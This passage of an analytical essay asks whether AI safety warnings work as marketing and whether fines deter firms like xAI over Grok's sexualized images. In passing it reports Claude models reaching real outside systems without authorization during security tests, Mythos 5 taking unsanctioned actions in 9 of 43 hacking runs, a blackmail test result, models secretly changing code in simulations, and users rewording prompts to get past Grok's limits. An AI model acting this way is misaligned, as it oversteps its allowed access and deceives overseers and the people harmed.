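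Anthropic said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* later explained that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

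Some coverage made Mythos sound further from the market than it was. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic had published a 244-page model card without putting the model on sale, which it had never done before, and that it had announced no plans for a commercial release. But Anthropic had already set prices for participants. After using up to $100 million in free credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also said it hoped eventually to offer models of this class widely.

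Demand is especially hard to measure in this case because most people who read about Mythos couldn't buy it. Anthropic later extended the program to about 150 more organizations, so security teams evidently wanted access. The publicity could also have helped sell Anthropic's other models. The Claude app's daily users jumped that spring, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had been in the news since February and may have attracted many of the new users. Mythos can't have caused Anthropic's thirtyfold growth, because nearly all of it came before the announcement.

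### Criti-hype and the bomb shelter

In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw credits the word "criti-hype" to Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel was complaining about critics who, in his view, accepted sellers' extravagant claims about a technology but predicted terrible effects instead of wonderful ones. Both sellers and critics told the audience that the technology was enormously powerful. Vinsel later discussed on a Vice podcast how the idea applies to talk of AI doom.

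By 2026 writers were using the word for warnings from the companies themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of the technology. This charge is more serious because Jones accuses the companies of arranging the free advertising that the critics Vinsel described gave them by mistake. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling investors how important their own work is. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly writes that stories of rogue AI generate press coverage and impress investors.

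The best-known accusation came from a competitor, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who told a podcaster that Anthropic's handling of Mythos was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb, are about to drop it on them, and will sell them a shelter for $100 million, as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026).

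Altman had an obvious interest in belittling a rival's product, and his own company had withheld GPT-2. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement of that decision. Altman's comparison is unfair in one respect, since the flaws were already in the software and Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of the protection. But companies often use free samples to win customers, and Anthropic profits if businesses come to fear what models like its own can do.

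Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He is responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over the danger of extinction and insisted that such warnings were not a marketing stunt. Serazio answers that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, even if nobody intends it to, because customers will assume a technology that could wipe out civilization can also manage their email.

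This is a good reason not to treat sincerity and marketing as opposites, but it doesn't show that warnings sell anything, and Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that they do. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. When companies pay to reach consumers, they evidently prefer to promise help with everyday tasks. Warnings may do more to persuade investors, who are paying for what the technology might become, but nobody has measured that either.

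### What disclosure costs

Stories about a dangerous model also reach people with the power to restrict it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a period when customers could not use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic restored access for some US organizations only after the government approved this and lifted export controls.

It is harder to show that disclosure loses customers. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Anthropic told investors that a safety incident could bring regulation and damage its reputation. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that customers might delay or cancel purchases because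 of the Pentagon dispute. But that dispute was about limits on military use of Claude, not test results. The law also requires companies to disclose such risks, and a long list helps protect them from lawsuits, so the filing is weak evidence about how much voluntary disclosure hurts a company.

Anthropic's behavior in the summer of 2026 is more informative. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. When a test has real victims, it is hard to separate a bad result from public misbehavior. These incidents also weaken Jones's claim in October that none of the industry's alarms, including those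 about losing control of AI, had come true.

If frightening stories reliably helped Anthropic, it should have emphasized this one. Instead, it told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration, not "misaligned goals", caused the incident, according to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic later walked the letter back. It might want to frighten customers and reassure legislators, but it can't easily do both with the same incident.

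Punishing companies for alarming disclosures would give them a reason to keep quiet. Suppose disclosure costs a company $D$ in ridicule, lost sales and regulation, after subtracting whatever the publicity is worth. If it hides the result, there is a probability $q$ that someone finds out, which would cost it $H$. A company that cares only about money discloses if

$$D < qH$$

If, for illustration, $H$ is \$50 million and $q$ is 10%, a company will disclose only if $D$, the cost of disclosing, is less than \$5 million. On this reasoning, some marketing value benefits the public, because it lowers $D$ and leads companies to publish more results. But it lowers $D$ most for results that make a model look powerful, so companies have less reason to publish results that are merely embarrassing.

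### Outsiders who checked

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also observed alarming behavior in its own tests. In August 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic didn't choose to break this news, and its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and was testing the model without its usual cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often customers would see such behavior.

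METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's broader claims about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

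METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was too thin to support such a calm conclusion. If Anthropic were exaggerating danger to sell its models, as the fear-marketing theory holds, an outside reviewer should have found the report too alarming. METR (2026) had similarly found in May that an earlier report didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research. A skeptic could fairly reply that METR's staff already take catastrophic AI risk seriously and would be inclined to ask for more caution, but METR did agree that the risk was low.

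The review also had limits. It was fairly brief, it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much more access for a second project the following month, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible, but readers can't check it.

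### Telling marketing from candor

A company that wanted publicity and a company that wanted to warn people would both publish a result as striking as the blackmail test, so readers can only tell them apart by what they would do differently.

A publicity seeker has little reason to report failures that make a product look merely unreliable. It also gains nothing from giving outsiders enough detail to prove it wrong. And it would like to announce a danger without giving up any sales. The three cases do unevenly on these tests:

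| Case | Unflattering results with no hint of power | Details that outsiders can check | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Repetitive text, sudden changes of topic, fires burning under water | Technical paper and a small model | OpenAI delayed the full model by almost nine months |
| Claude Opus 4 | Early versions obeyed dangerous requests | Description of the scenario, and later the code | None known from the blackmail result |
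| Claude Mythos Preview | A months-long gap in safeguards, in a later risk report | Technical details of some flaws that developers had patched | Anthropic restricted access but still sold it |

GPT-2 looks less like a stunt than its critics suggested. OpenAI admitted that it usually needed several tries to get a good sample and that it had picked its published examples by hand. Outsiders could test the claim about GPT-2's ability even though OpenAI withheld the training code and data. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August 2019 OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI had also found no malicious uses of the versions it had released. The fear may therefore have been exaggerated, at least for the smaller models, but OpenAI could still have been sincere. It had little to sell at the time and gave the complete model away within the year.

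After the headlines about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models, including its competitors', and emphasized that the problem wasn't unique to Claude, Willison recounts in *Agentic Misalignment*. This is the strongest evidence of candor in the Opus 4 case. Sharing the blame protects a company's reputation, but it also undermines any claim that blackmail shows Claude to be uniquely advanced. In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, including one at the UK AI Security Institute, described four more kinds of failure in simulations, such as secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud.

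The original system card also disclosed a less dramatic problem. Early versions of Opus 4 had complied with dangerous requests, though Anthropic said it had since reduced this (Fortune, 2025). Such compliance makes a model look badly trained, and few newspapers would lead with it. Opus 4 does worst on the last test, since Anthropic put the model on sale the same day it reported the blackmail and so lost no sales to a delay. The same-day release could be reasonable if Anthropic judged that ordinary use wouldn't recreate such a contrived situation.

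Mythos Preview is the hardest case. Part of Anthropic's central claim was easy to check, because developers had patched the flaws it described in detail. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once developers have fixed a flaw, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the document hasn't changed since April. This can prove that Anthropic knew of a particular flaw, but nobody could verify the total of "thousands" on the day of the announcement. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, found the security risks credible and called the restriction a reasonable trade-off.

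Anthropic has also published failures that would not impress customers. Its August 2026 risk report disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other failures, including unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and a model trained directly on misaligned behavior.

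Amodei counts the delay of Mythos among the safety measures that cost Anthropic the most. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks Anthropic had to take several of them for other reasons. The delay was fairly short: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with cyber safeguards, to the public on June 9, according to the timeline on mythos.one, a personal website. In the meantime, some of the world's largest companies were using Mythos Preview and learning what it could do, which is close to what Anthropic would have wanted for sales purposes.

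## Are legal penalties large and fast enough to outweigh the gain?

By early December 2026, eleven months after Grok flooded X with sexualized images, neither the European Union nor Britain had fined Elon Musk's companies for it. The largest fines EU and British laws allow would probably exceed anything the companies gained in those weeks. But a company deciding whether to loosen a safeguard also has to consider how likely a fine is and how many years it would have before paying.

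### How big a fine has to be

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more from it than the punishment will cost them on average. A simple version for companies is that a penalty $F$, which a regulator or court imposes with probability $p$ after $t$ years, deters only if

$$\frac{pF}{(1+r)^t} > G$$

Here $G$ is the gain from the misconduct, and $r$ is the discount rate, roughly the yearly return the company can earn on its money while it waits to pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $G$ is \$50 million, $p$ is 0.3, $t$ is 3 and $r$ is 10%. The fine must then exceed about \$222 million, more than four times the gain.

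Most of that multiple comes from the chance that the company is never fined. With a 30% chance of a fine, the fine would have to be \$167 million even if the company had to pay at once. Doubling the chance to 60% and keeping the three-year wait would cut the required fine to \$111 million. But the formula understates the harm from delay, because it leaves out what the company can keep earning from the misconduct until somebody stops it.

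Nobody has published an estimate of the gain, $G$, from Grok's images. A gain of \$50 million would be about 14% of what Grok and X subscriptions brought in during 2025, which is plausible for a burst of use that had largely faded by April. But if the permissive feature added \$50 million to revenue every year, and investors valued each extra dollar of yearly revenue at \$20, the gain would be \$1 billion, and the fine would have to exceed \$4.4 billion.

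The formula also assumes that whoever makes a decision later pays for it, as if a company were one person. Employees who drop a safeguard may have left by the time the company is fined, and people who bought SpaceX shares in 2026 will bear part of the cost of what xAI did before they invested. A fine could be large enough to outweigh the company's gain and still not worry the people who make the decisions.

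### Eleven months of open cases

| Who is acting | Latest known status | Maximum penalty in law | Penalty over the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Investigating since January 26, 2026, with no decision by December 3 | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | None |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Investigating since January 12, and narrowed the case in October | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | None |
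| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Investigating since February | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater | None announced |
| California | Still investigating in April | Depends on the law used and the number of violations | None announced |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued on November 23 | Depends on the law used and the number of violations | None |
| Private plaintiffs | Class actions pending in May | No single limit | None announced |

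The European Commission is acting under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into whether X did this properly before building Grok into the platform, and whether it sent the Commission the special risk report that such a change requires. The Commission can therefore fine X for failing to prepare, without having to prove that each image was illegal.

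The European Commission has already fined the shopping site Temu €200 million on similar grounds, according to Sarah K (2026) in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*. Temu's risk assessment had relied on general information about e-commerce and neglected the dangers of Temu's own service. X may have done worse, since the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk.

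In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, for violations unrelated to Grok's images. AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) gives the reasons as a lack of transparency, the misleading design of the blue checkmark for supposedly verified accounts, and X's failure to give researchers access to public data. X appealed in February, and in July the Commission accepted its plan to correct the violations.

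That case took two years to reach a fine, and others have moved more slowly. In April 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It did not publish preliminary findings until December 3, 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), so a fine could still be many months away. If the Grok case takes as long as X's first one, a decision will come around January 2028, and X can then appeal.

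A fine of €120 million, or about \$137 million, imposed after three years would deter a company from seeking a \$50 million gain only if the probability of the fine was at least 49%. For a fine as large as Temu's, the probability would need to be about 29%. Regulators might achieve these probabilities, but a company could reasonably think its own chance of being fined was lower.

### Fast starts in Britain, slow payment in Ireland

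Ofcom contacted X on January 5, while the images were still spreading, and opened its investigation a week later. In February Ofcom (2026) wrote that such cases typically take months. On October 14 it was still gathering evidence, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue provisional findings and let X respond before making a final decision. It hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

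Ofcom had also narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that accounts without age checks could reach some pornography on X in certain circumstances, a fault unrelated to the Grok reports. X fixed the fault immediately, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making any findings. The fix protects children better, but companies also learn that they can sometimes avoid a penalty by fixing a problem after a regulator notices it, which lowers $p$ in the next case.

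Ofcom has collected very little of the money it is owed in fines, but this is weak evidence about whether X would pay. Oliver Griffiths, its head of online safety, told a House of Lords committee that it had imposed 31 fines totaling over £7 million and that only two of the 11 companies fined had paid (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). They paid £135,000 between them, about 2% of the total. Most of the companies were small and based overseas, and some had organized themselves to avoid enforcement. Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more often, partly because they tend to have assets in Britain that courts can seize.

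Irish fines are much larger but take even longer to collect. Ireland regulates many American technology companies' use of personal data because they have their European headquarters there. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Irish data regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than half of one percent. Companies can contest each fine and owe nothing until a court confirms it. They may eventually pay most of this money.

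The latest example is a €403 million fine for Google's use of location data. *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the investigation began in 2020, about six years before the fine. If Google pays in 2030, the fine will be equivalent to only about €155 million in 2020, at a 10% annual discount rate. The regulator began investigating Grok in February 2026, so on the same schedule it would issue a fine in 2032.

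### American lawsuits count violations

Many American state consumer laws set a penalty for each violation instead of a share of revenue. California's unfair competition law, for example, allows up to \$2,500 per violation. The maximum would be \$25 million if a court counted 10,000 images as separate violations, but only \$2,500 if it counted the release of the feature as a single violation. Lawyers can therefore argue for years about how to count violations, and a company can't easily predict the penalty.

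Uncertainty about the penalty doesn't necessarily make a lawsuit less frightening. The sexualized images are estimated to number in the millions, so even a small chance that a court would treat each one as a separate violation could matter more than a likely but modest fine. But Virginia and Oregon didn't sue until November, and California's investigation had been open since January without a publicly announced penalty.

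Victims can also sue. According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, SpaceX disclosed that it faced "putative" class actions, meaning a judge hasn't yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent everyone in a similar position. That decision matters because most women whose pictures Grok altered couldn't afford to sue alone, and many may not know the pictures exist. Courts also have to decide whether Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for users' posts, covers images that a company's own AI made. The company has a weaker claim to that protection than it would for a picture someone else had drawn.

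### Governments can get results before they can get money

The quickest official penalties were temporary blocks. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within weeks. The delay $t$ before these penalties was close to zero, and xAI had no chance to appeal first.

Temporary national blocks probably cost xAI little money. If a country accounted for 5% of the \$365 million that Grok and X subscriptions earned in a year, a share invented for illustration, a four-week block would cost about \$1.4 million. A short block in one middle-income country can't plausibly cancel a \$50 million gain. A block matters more as a threat, since the government can extend it and other governments may copy it.

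X has given in to such a threat before. Brazil blocked it in 2024 after it refused to obey a judge's order, and it later complied, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). In a milder example, Ireland's data regulator asked X in November 2026 to stop training AI models on information about other people that Grok Bot had gathered, and X suspended the practice, EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reports. This happened long before the regulator could have collected a fine.

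But regulators can stop misconduct without deterring it. A company that expects only a request can release a risky feature, withdraw it when a regulator objects, and keep what it gained in the meantime, including any new users. This fails only if a block or later fine costs the company more than it earned before withdrawing the feature.

### The most SpaceX could owe

Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) gives SpaceX's 2025 revenue as \$18.67 billion. The AI unit, which contains X and xAI, brought in \$818 million in the first quarter of 2026, or about \$3.3 billion at a yearly rate. The maximum fines depend heavily on which revenue counts:

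| Law | Share of revenue | Using all of SpaceX | Using the AI unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% | \$1.12 billion | \$196 million |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% | \$1.87 billion | \$327 million |
| EU privacy law (GDPR) | 4% | \$747 million | \$131 million |

SpaceX's lawyers would presumably argue for the smaller figures. The UK law counts only "qualifying" revenue, which probably excludes rocket launches. But the DSA uses turnover in the year before the decision, so the maximum fine rises if a company grows while its case is pending. SpaceX's AI business earned \$7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, mostly for reasons unrelated to Grok's images.

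These limits are high enough to deter a company from seeking a \$50 million gain. A \$1.12 billion fine paid three years later would do so even if its probability were only 6%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the limits prevent them from offsetting a low probability with a larger fine. A \$1 billion gain would be worth taking even if the company were certain to pay a \$1.12 billion fine three years later.

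A worldwide scandal can lead to several penalties, which the company has to add up. With invented odds and amounts:

| Case | Probability | Penalty | Years until payment | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 30% | \$150 million | 2 | \$37 million |
| UK | 30% | \$60 million | 2 | \$15 million |
| Ireland | 20% | \$100 million | 6 | \$11 million |
| US states and private suits | 30% | \$100 million | 3 | \$23 million |
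| Total | | | | \$86 million |

None of these cases alone would outweigh a \$50 million gain, but together they would. Legal fees and managers' time would add to the cost even if the company won. On assumptions like these, legal costs would make a short burst of notoriety unprofitable, but they would be much too small to do the same for a feature that permanently enlarges the business.

### What SpaceX told its investors

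In a prospectus for its planned public share sale, which Reuters reviewed in April 2026, SpaceX warned that the investigations could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". Reuters couldn't tell whether the warning applied to all of SpaceX or only to xAI.

In its public filing in May, SpaceX warned that two Grok modes could raise the risk of "regulatory scrutiny, enforcement actions, litigation, or claims of harm", PC Gamer reports. The modes are "Spicy", which makes racier images and videos, and "Unhinged", a deliberately combative voice mode. SpaceX also mentioned a possible advertiser backlash and limits on distributing its products. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* adds that SpaceX listed "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" among the possible results.

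Such warnings show that by May SpaceX's management had considered the legal risk of these modes and chosen to keep offering them, though the law requires the warnings, so they aren't forecasts. Musk had said in March that Grok's image generator would allow anything allowed in an R-rated film. Explicit pictures of imaginary adults are legal in many countries, so keeping "Spicy" mode doesn't necessarily mean accepting explicit pictures of real women.

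SpaceX also reported setting aside \$530 million for lawsuits as of December 2025, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, which notes that some of the money could be for complaints about Grok's images. The flood of images had only just begun that month, and neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had opened its Grok case. Accountants can adjust a year-end reserve for later developments in disputes that already existed, but the image scandal seems unlikely to account for most of the \$530 million.

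The reserve then shrank while the cases over Grok multiplied. In August SpaceX reported \$354 million for losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable", according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists privacy claims and patent disputes alongside the deepfake cases, so the reserve may have shrunk only because SpaceX settled a different lawsuit. A small reserve also doesn't mean that SpaceX expects to escape a fine, because this accounting standard doesn't require a company to set money aside for an investigation whose outcome it can't yet estimate.

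The \$530 million reserve is 0.03% of the \$1.75 trillion that SpaceX hoped to be worth when it listed, but deterrence depends on how a penalty compares with the gain from the misconduct, not with the company's total value. The reserve is larger than a year's revenue from Grok and X subscriptions. If the images alone had cost SpaceX that much, the cost would very probably have exceeded the gain.

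### New laws on undressing people

In the first week of December 2026, a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person in a photo appear naked, began to apply under the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems. The DSA requires large platforms to manage risks, but the new ban covers the tool itself, so it could apply to a separate app that never posts to a social network. This matters because the Grok app kept making such images after X had restricted Grok's account.

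The AI Act's highest fines, for prohibited practices, are €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Seven percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue is \$1.31 billion. A ban could also raise $p$, since a regulator may find it easier to show that a tool undresses people than that a company assessed its risks carelessly. No one can be punished under the ban for images made in January. For Grok, much will depend on how regulators treat a general image generator with weak safeguards, which is harder to act against than an app that advertises undressing.

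The United States already had the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of a real person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek penalties of more than \$50,000 per violation. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, so the 48-hour rule wasn't in force during the Grok scandal.

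The act helps victims more than it deters companies. A platform that removes images on time has met its duty, even if its own chatbot made them, and it keeps any users the feature attracted. The victim also has to find the picture first, and by the time she has done that and waited two days, most of the people likely to see it probably will have. Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, which may not be explicit enough for the act to cover.

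The criminal part was in force in January, but it applies more easily to a user who asks for an image and spreads it than to the company. To convict the company, prosecutors would have to show that it knowingly published a particular picture that its software had posted automatically. Britain also made users more liable on February 6, 2026, when it became illegal to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it.

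### Is the gap in the law or in its enforcement?

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs another prohibition. She examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a system related to it. X therefore already had a duty to assess Grok's risks, and the Commission could punish X for not doing so. X discussed child sexual abuse material in its reports, but in one of them it rated the material's spread a "low risk item". On this view, regulators had good reason to act before the scandal, and a new law won't help if they enforce it just as slowly.

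She also regards the case as a test for everything else the DSA covers. Hardly anyone defends sexual images of children. If the Commission can't impose serious consequences there, it will find it harder to act on disinformation or addictive design, where people disagree about what is harmful. (She counts all of the estimated 23,000 images of children as abuse material, although the estimate also included pictures in swimwear.)

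People who want new rules have a better case in Britain, where the law itself kept Ofcom from acting. Ofcom explained in February that it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person in private doesn't fit either category. Ofcom could require age checks if the service published pornography, but that wouldn't protect the woman in the picture. The UK's data regulator does have power over how Grok uses personal data, and it opened its own investigation of X and xAI the same day.

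Griffiths also asked the Lords committee to consider faster powers. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a platform's payments or advertising, or to block it, but it needs nearly as much evidence for an urgent temporary order as for a permanent one. He suggested that a reasonable suspicion of a breach should be enough when the public faces serious harm. He also raised the possibility of letting Ofcom itself order a company to act during an investigation. Either change would have helped in January, when X introduced restrictions in stages over about two weeks. Under its existing powers, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

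The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Where the law already covered Grok, as Vergnolle argues the DSA did, a prompt decision would do more than another prohibition. Regulators needed new powers where the law left out private conversations with a chatbot. Vergnolle's reading of the DSA is still untested, and if the courts reject it, European law will also prove to have had a gap.

On September 24, 2026, the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's appeal against the €120 million fine. It accused the European Commission of "regulatory overreach" for trying to control American companies outside its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Trump had called the fine censorship, and the State Department later imposed sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. A Commission spokesman replied that the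 EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that it would defend the fine in court.

The censorship charge is somewhat plausible against a law that requires platforms to reduce vaguely defined risks, because a cautious company may delete legal speech to be safe. It is much weaker against the €120 million fine, which was about checkmarks, advertising records and access to data. It is also hard to apply to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Congress itself restricted such images in the Take It Down Act, and two American states are suing the same companies over them.

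Even a weak objection can reduce deterrence if it makes the Commission hesitate. The Commission has to consider tariffs and sanctions when it sets a fine, although its spokesman denied that the X case would affect trade talks. If American pressure halved both the probability of a fine and its size, the expected penalty would fall by three quarters. Companies without such a powerful government behind them can't count on the same help, so the EU's fine against Chinese-owned Temu may be a poor guide to what Musk's companies will face. The Paris criminal case has also met American resistance.

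### When a chatbot breaks no rule

Much viral misbehavior is legal. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a columnist to leave his wife and compared a reporter to Hitler. Neither remark would normally support a lawsuit, because defamation requires a false statement of fact and an insult is usually an opinion. Nobody lost money, and Microsoft hadn't promised that its chatbot would be polite. The chance of a penalty, $p$, is close to zero for behavior like this, so even large fines wouldn't offset a gain in users.

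Racist and antisemitic posts are harder to classify. Denying the Holocaust, as Tay did, is a crime in France and Germany but protected speech in the United States. Even where such a statement is illegal, liability usually depends on what the speaker intended, and prosecutors would have to connect a chatbot's words to a decision by someone at the company. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 upset many people, but any one of them would struggle to show a loss that a court could compensate.

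The DSA might cover some of this. The Commission's Grok investigation covers "serious negative consequences to physical and mental well-being" as well as illegal content, so a very large platform may have to plan for the risk that its chatbot will frighten or manipulate users. Bing has had the same duties since the Commission designated it a very large search engine in April 2023, two months after the Sydney incidents. If Microsoft released Sydney in Europe today without assessing the risk, it could in theory face a fine of up to 6% of its turnover. But the Commission would have to show a serious risk to users' well-being, and a few embarrassing conversations with journalists probably wouldn't be enough.

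Lawmakers could go further and forbid chatbots to be abusive or disturbing, but such a rule would be hard to write without also banning things people enjoy. Users who turn on Grok's "Unhinged" mode have asked it to insult them. Others want a chatbot to play a murderer in a story or a jealous partner in a game, and it may then produce the same words that horrified Sydney's readers.

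## What else could change the incentives?

Apple can remove an app without proving that anyone broke a law, and a bank can decline to license a chatbot because it insults people. Pressures like these can address behavior that courts can't, and some work within days. But each affects only one or two of the steps that turn attention into revenue. Keeping new people from installing an app, for example, does little to reduce revenue from those who already pay for it.

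### App stores

Apple and Google can limit who tries a phone app, because most people get their apps from the two companies' stores. In January 2026, three US senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok by enforcing their existing terms of service, including Apple's ban on objectionable content, AppleInsider reported.

Apple left X and Grok in its store but privately pressured their makers. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter that Apple sent the senators on January 30 and that NBC News later obtained. Apple had found that both apps violated its guidelines and demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected the first update because the "changes didn't go far enough". It then accepted a revised version of X but rejected a revised Grok and warned that it might remove Grok from the store. It approved a later version of Grok that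 it considered substantially improved.

All of this took less than a month, whereas the European Commission still hadn't reached a decision after ten months. Apple didn't need to collect evidence for a court or wait for an appeal. Removal would also have hurt xAI immediately. Based on Similarweb's estimate of 16 million downloads in January, Grok would have lost about 7 million installs during two weeks outside both stores. People who already had the app could have kept using it, and anyone could still have opened Grok's website.

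It is harder to say how much Apple's threat achieved. The Next Web thinks the threat explains why xAI kept changing its restrictions in January, but several governments were threatening the company in the same weeks. NBC News found that people could still get around some of the limits by rewording requests, and Reuters reporters obtained near-nude images of real people in February, after Apple had approved the app.

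Apple had several reasons to hesitate before removing Grok. In August 2025 Musk accused it of promoting ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store, which he called an "unequivocal antitrust violation" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI's Sam Altman*). His companies sued Apple and OpenAI later that month. If Apple had removed Grok five months later, Musk's lawyers would have had a new example to show the court, however good Apple's reasons were. Many people also follow the news on X, and most of them had nothing to do with the images.

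Politics may have mattered too. Ron Wyden's office contrasted the stores' inaction with how quickly they had removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. Apple probably had less to fear from three opposition senators than from the administration. Commissions are a less convincing explanation. Apple takes up to 30% of app subscriptions, but its share would have been only about $126,000 even on Grok's best reported day in July 2025.

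Apple and Google also miss many violations in their app stores. *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), from Senator Ossoff's office, cites an investigation that found the two stores carried dozens of apps that digitally undress people. Those apps had no famous owner who might sue, so fear of Musk can't fully explain the weak enforcement.

Apple's threat was a poor deterrent because Apple kept it secret. Other developers couldn't learn from a warning they hadn't heard about, and Musk could boast about Grok's rank in Apple's charts while Apple was rejecting its updates. Apple could instead leave an app out of the charts for as long as it breaks the rules. That would take away some free publicity without cutting off existing users, though Musk's antitrust complaint was already about rankings.

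### Business and government buyers

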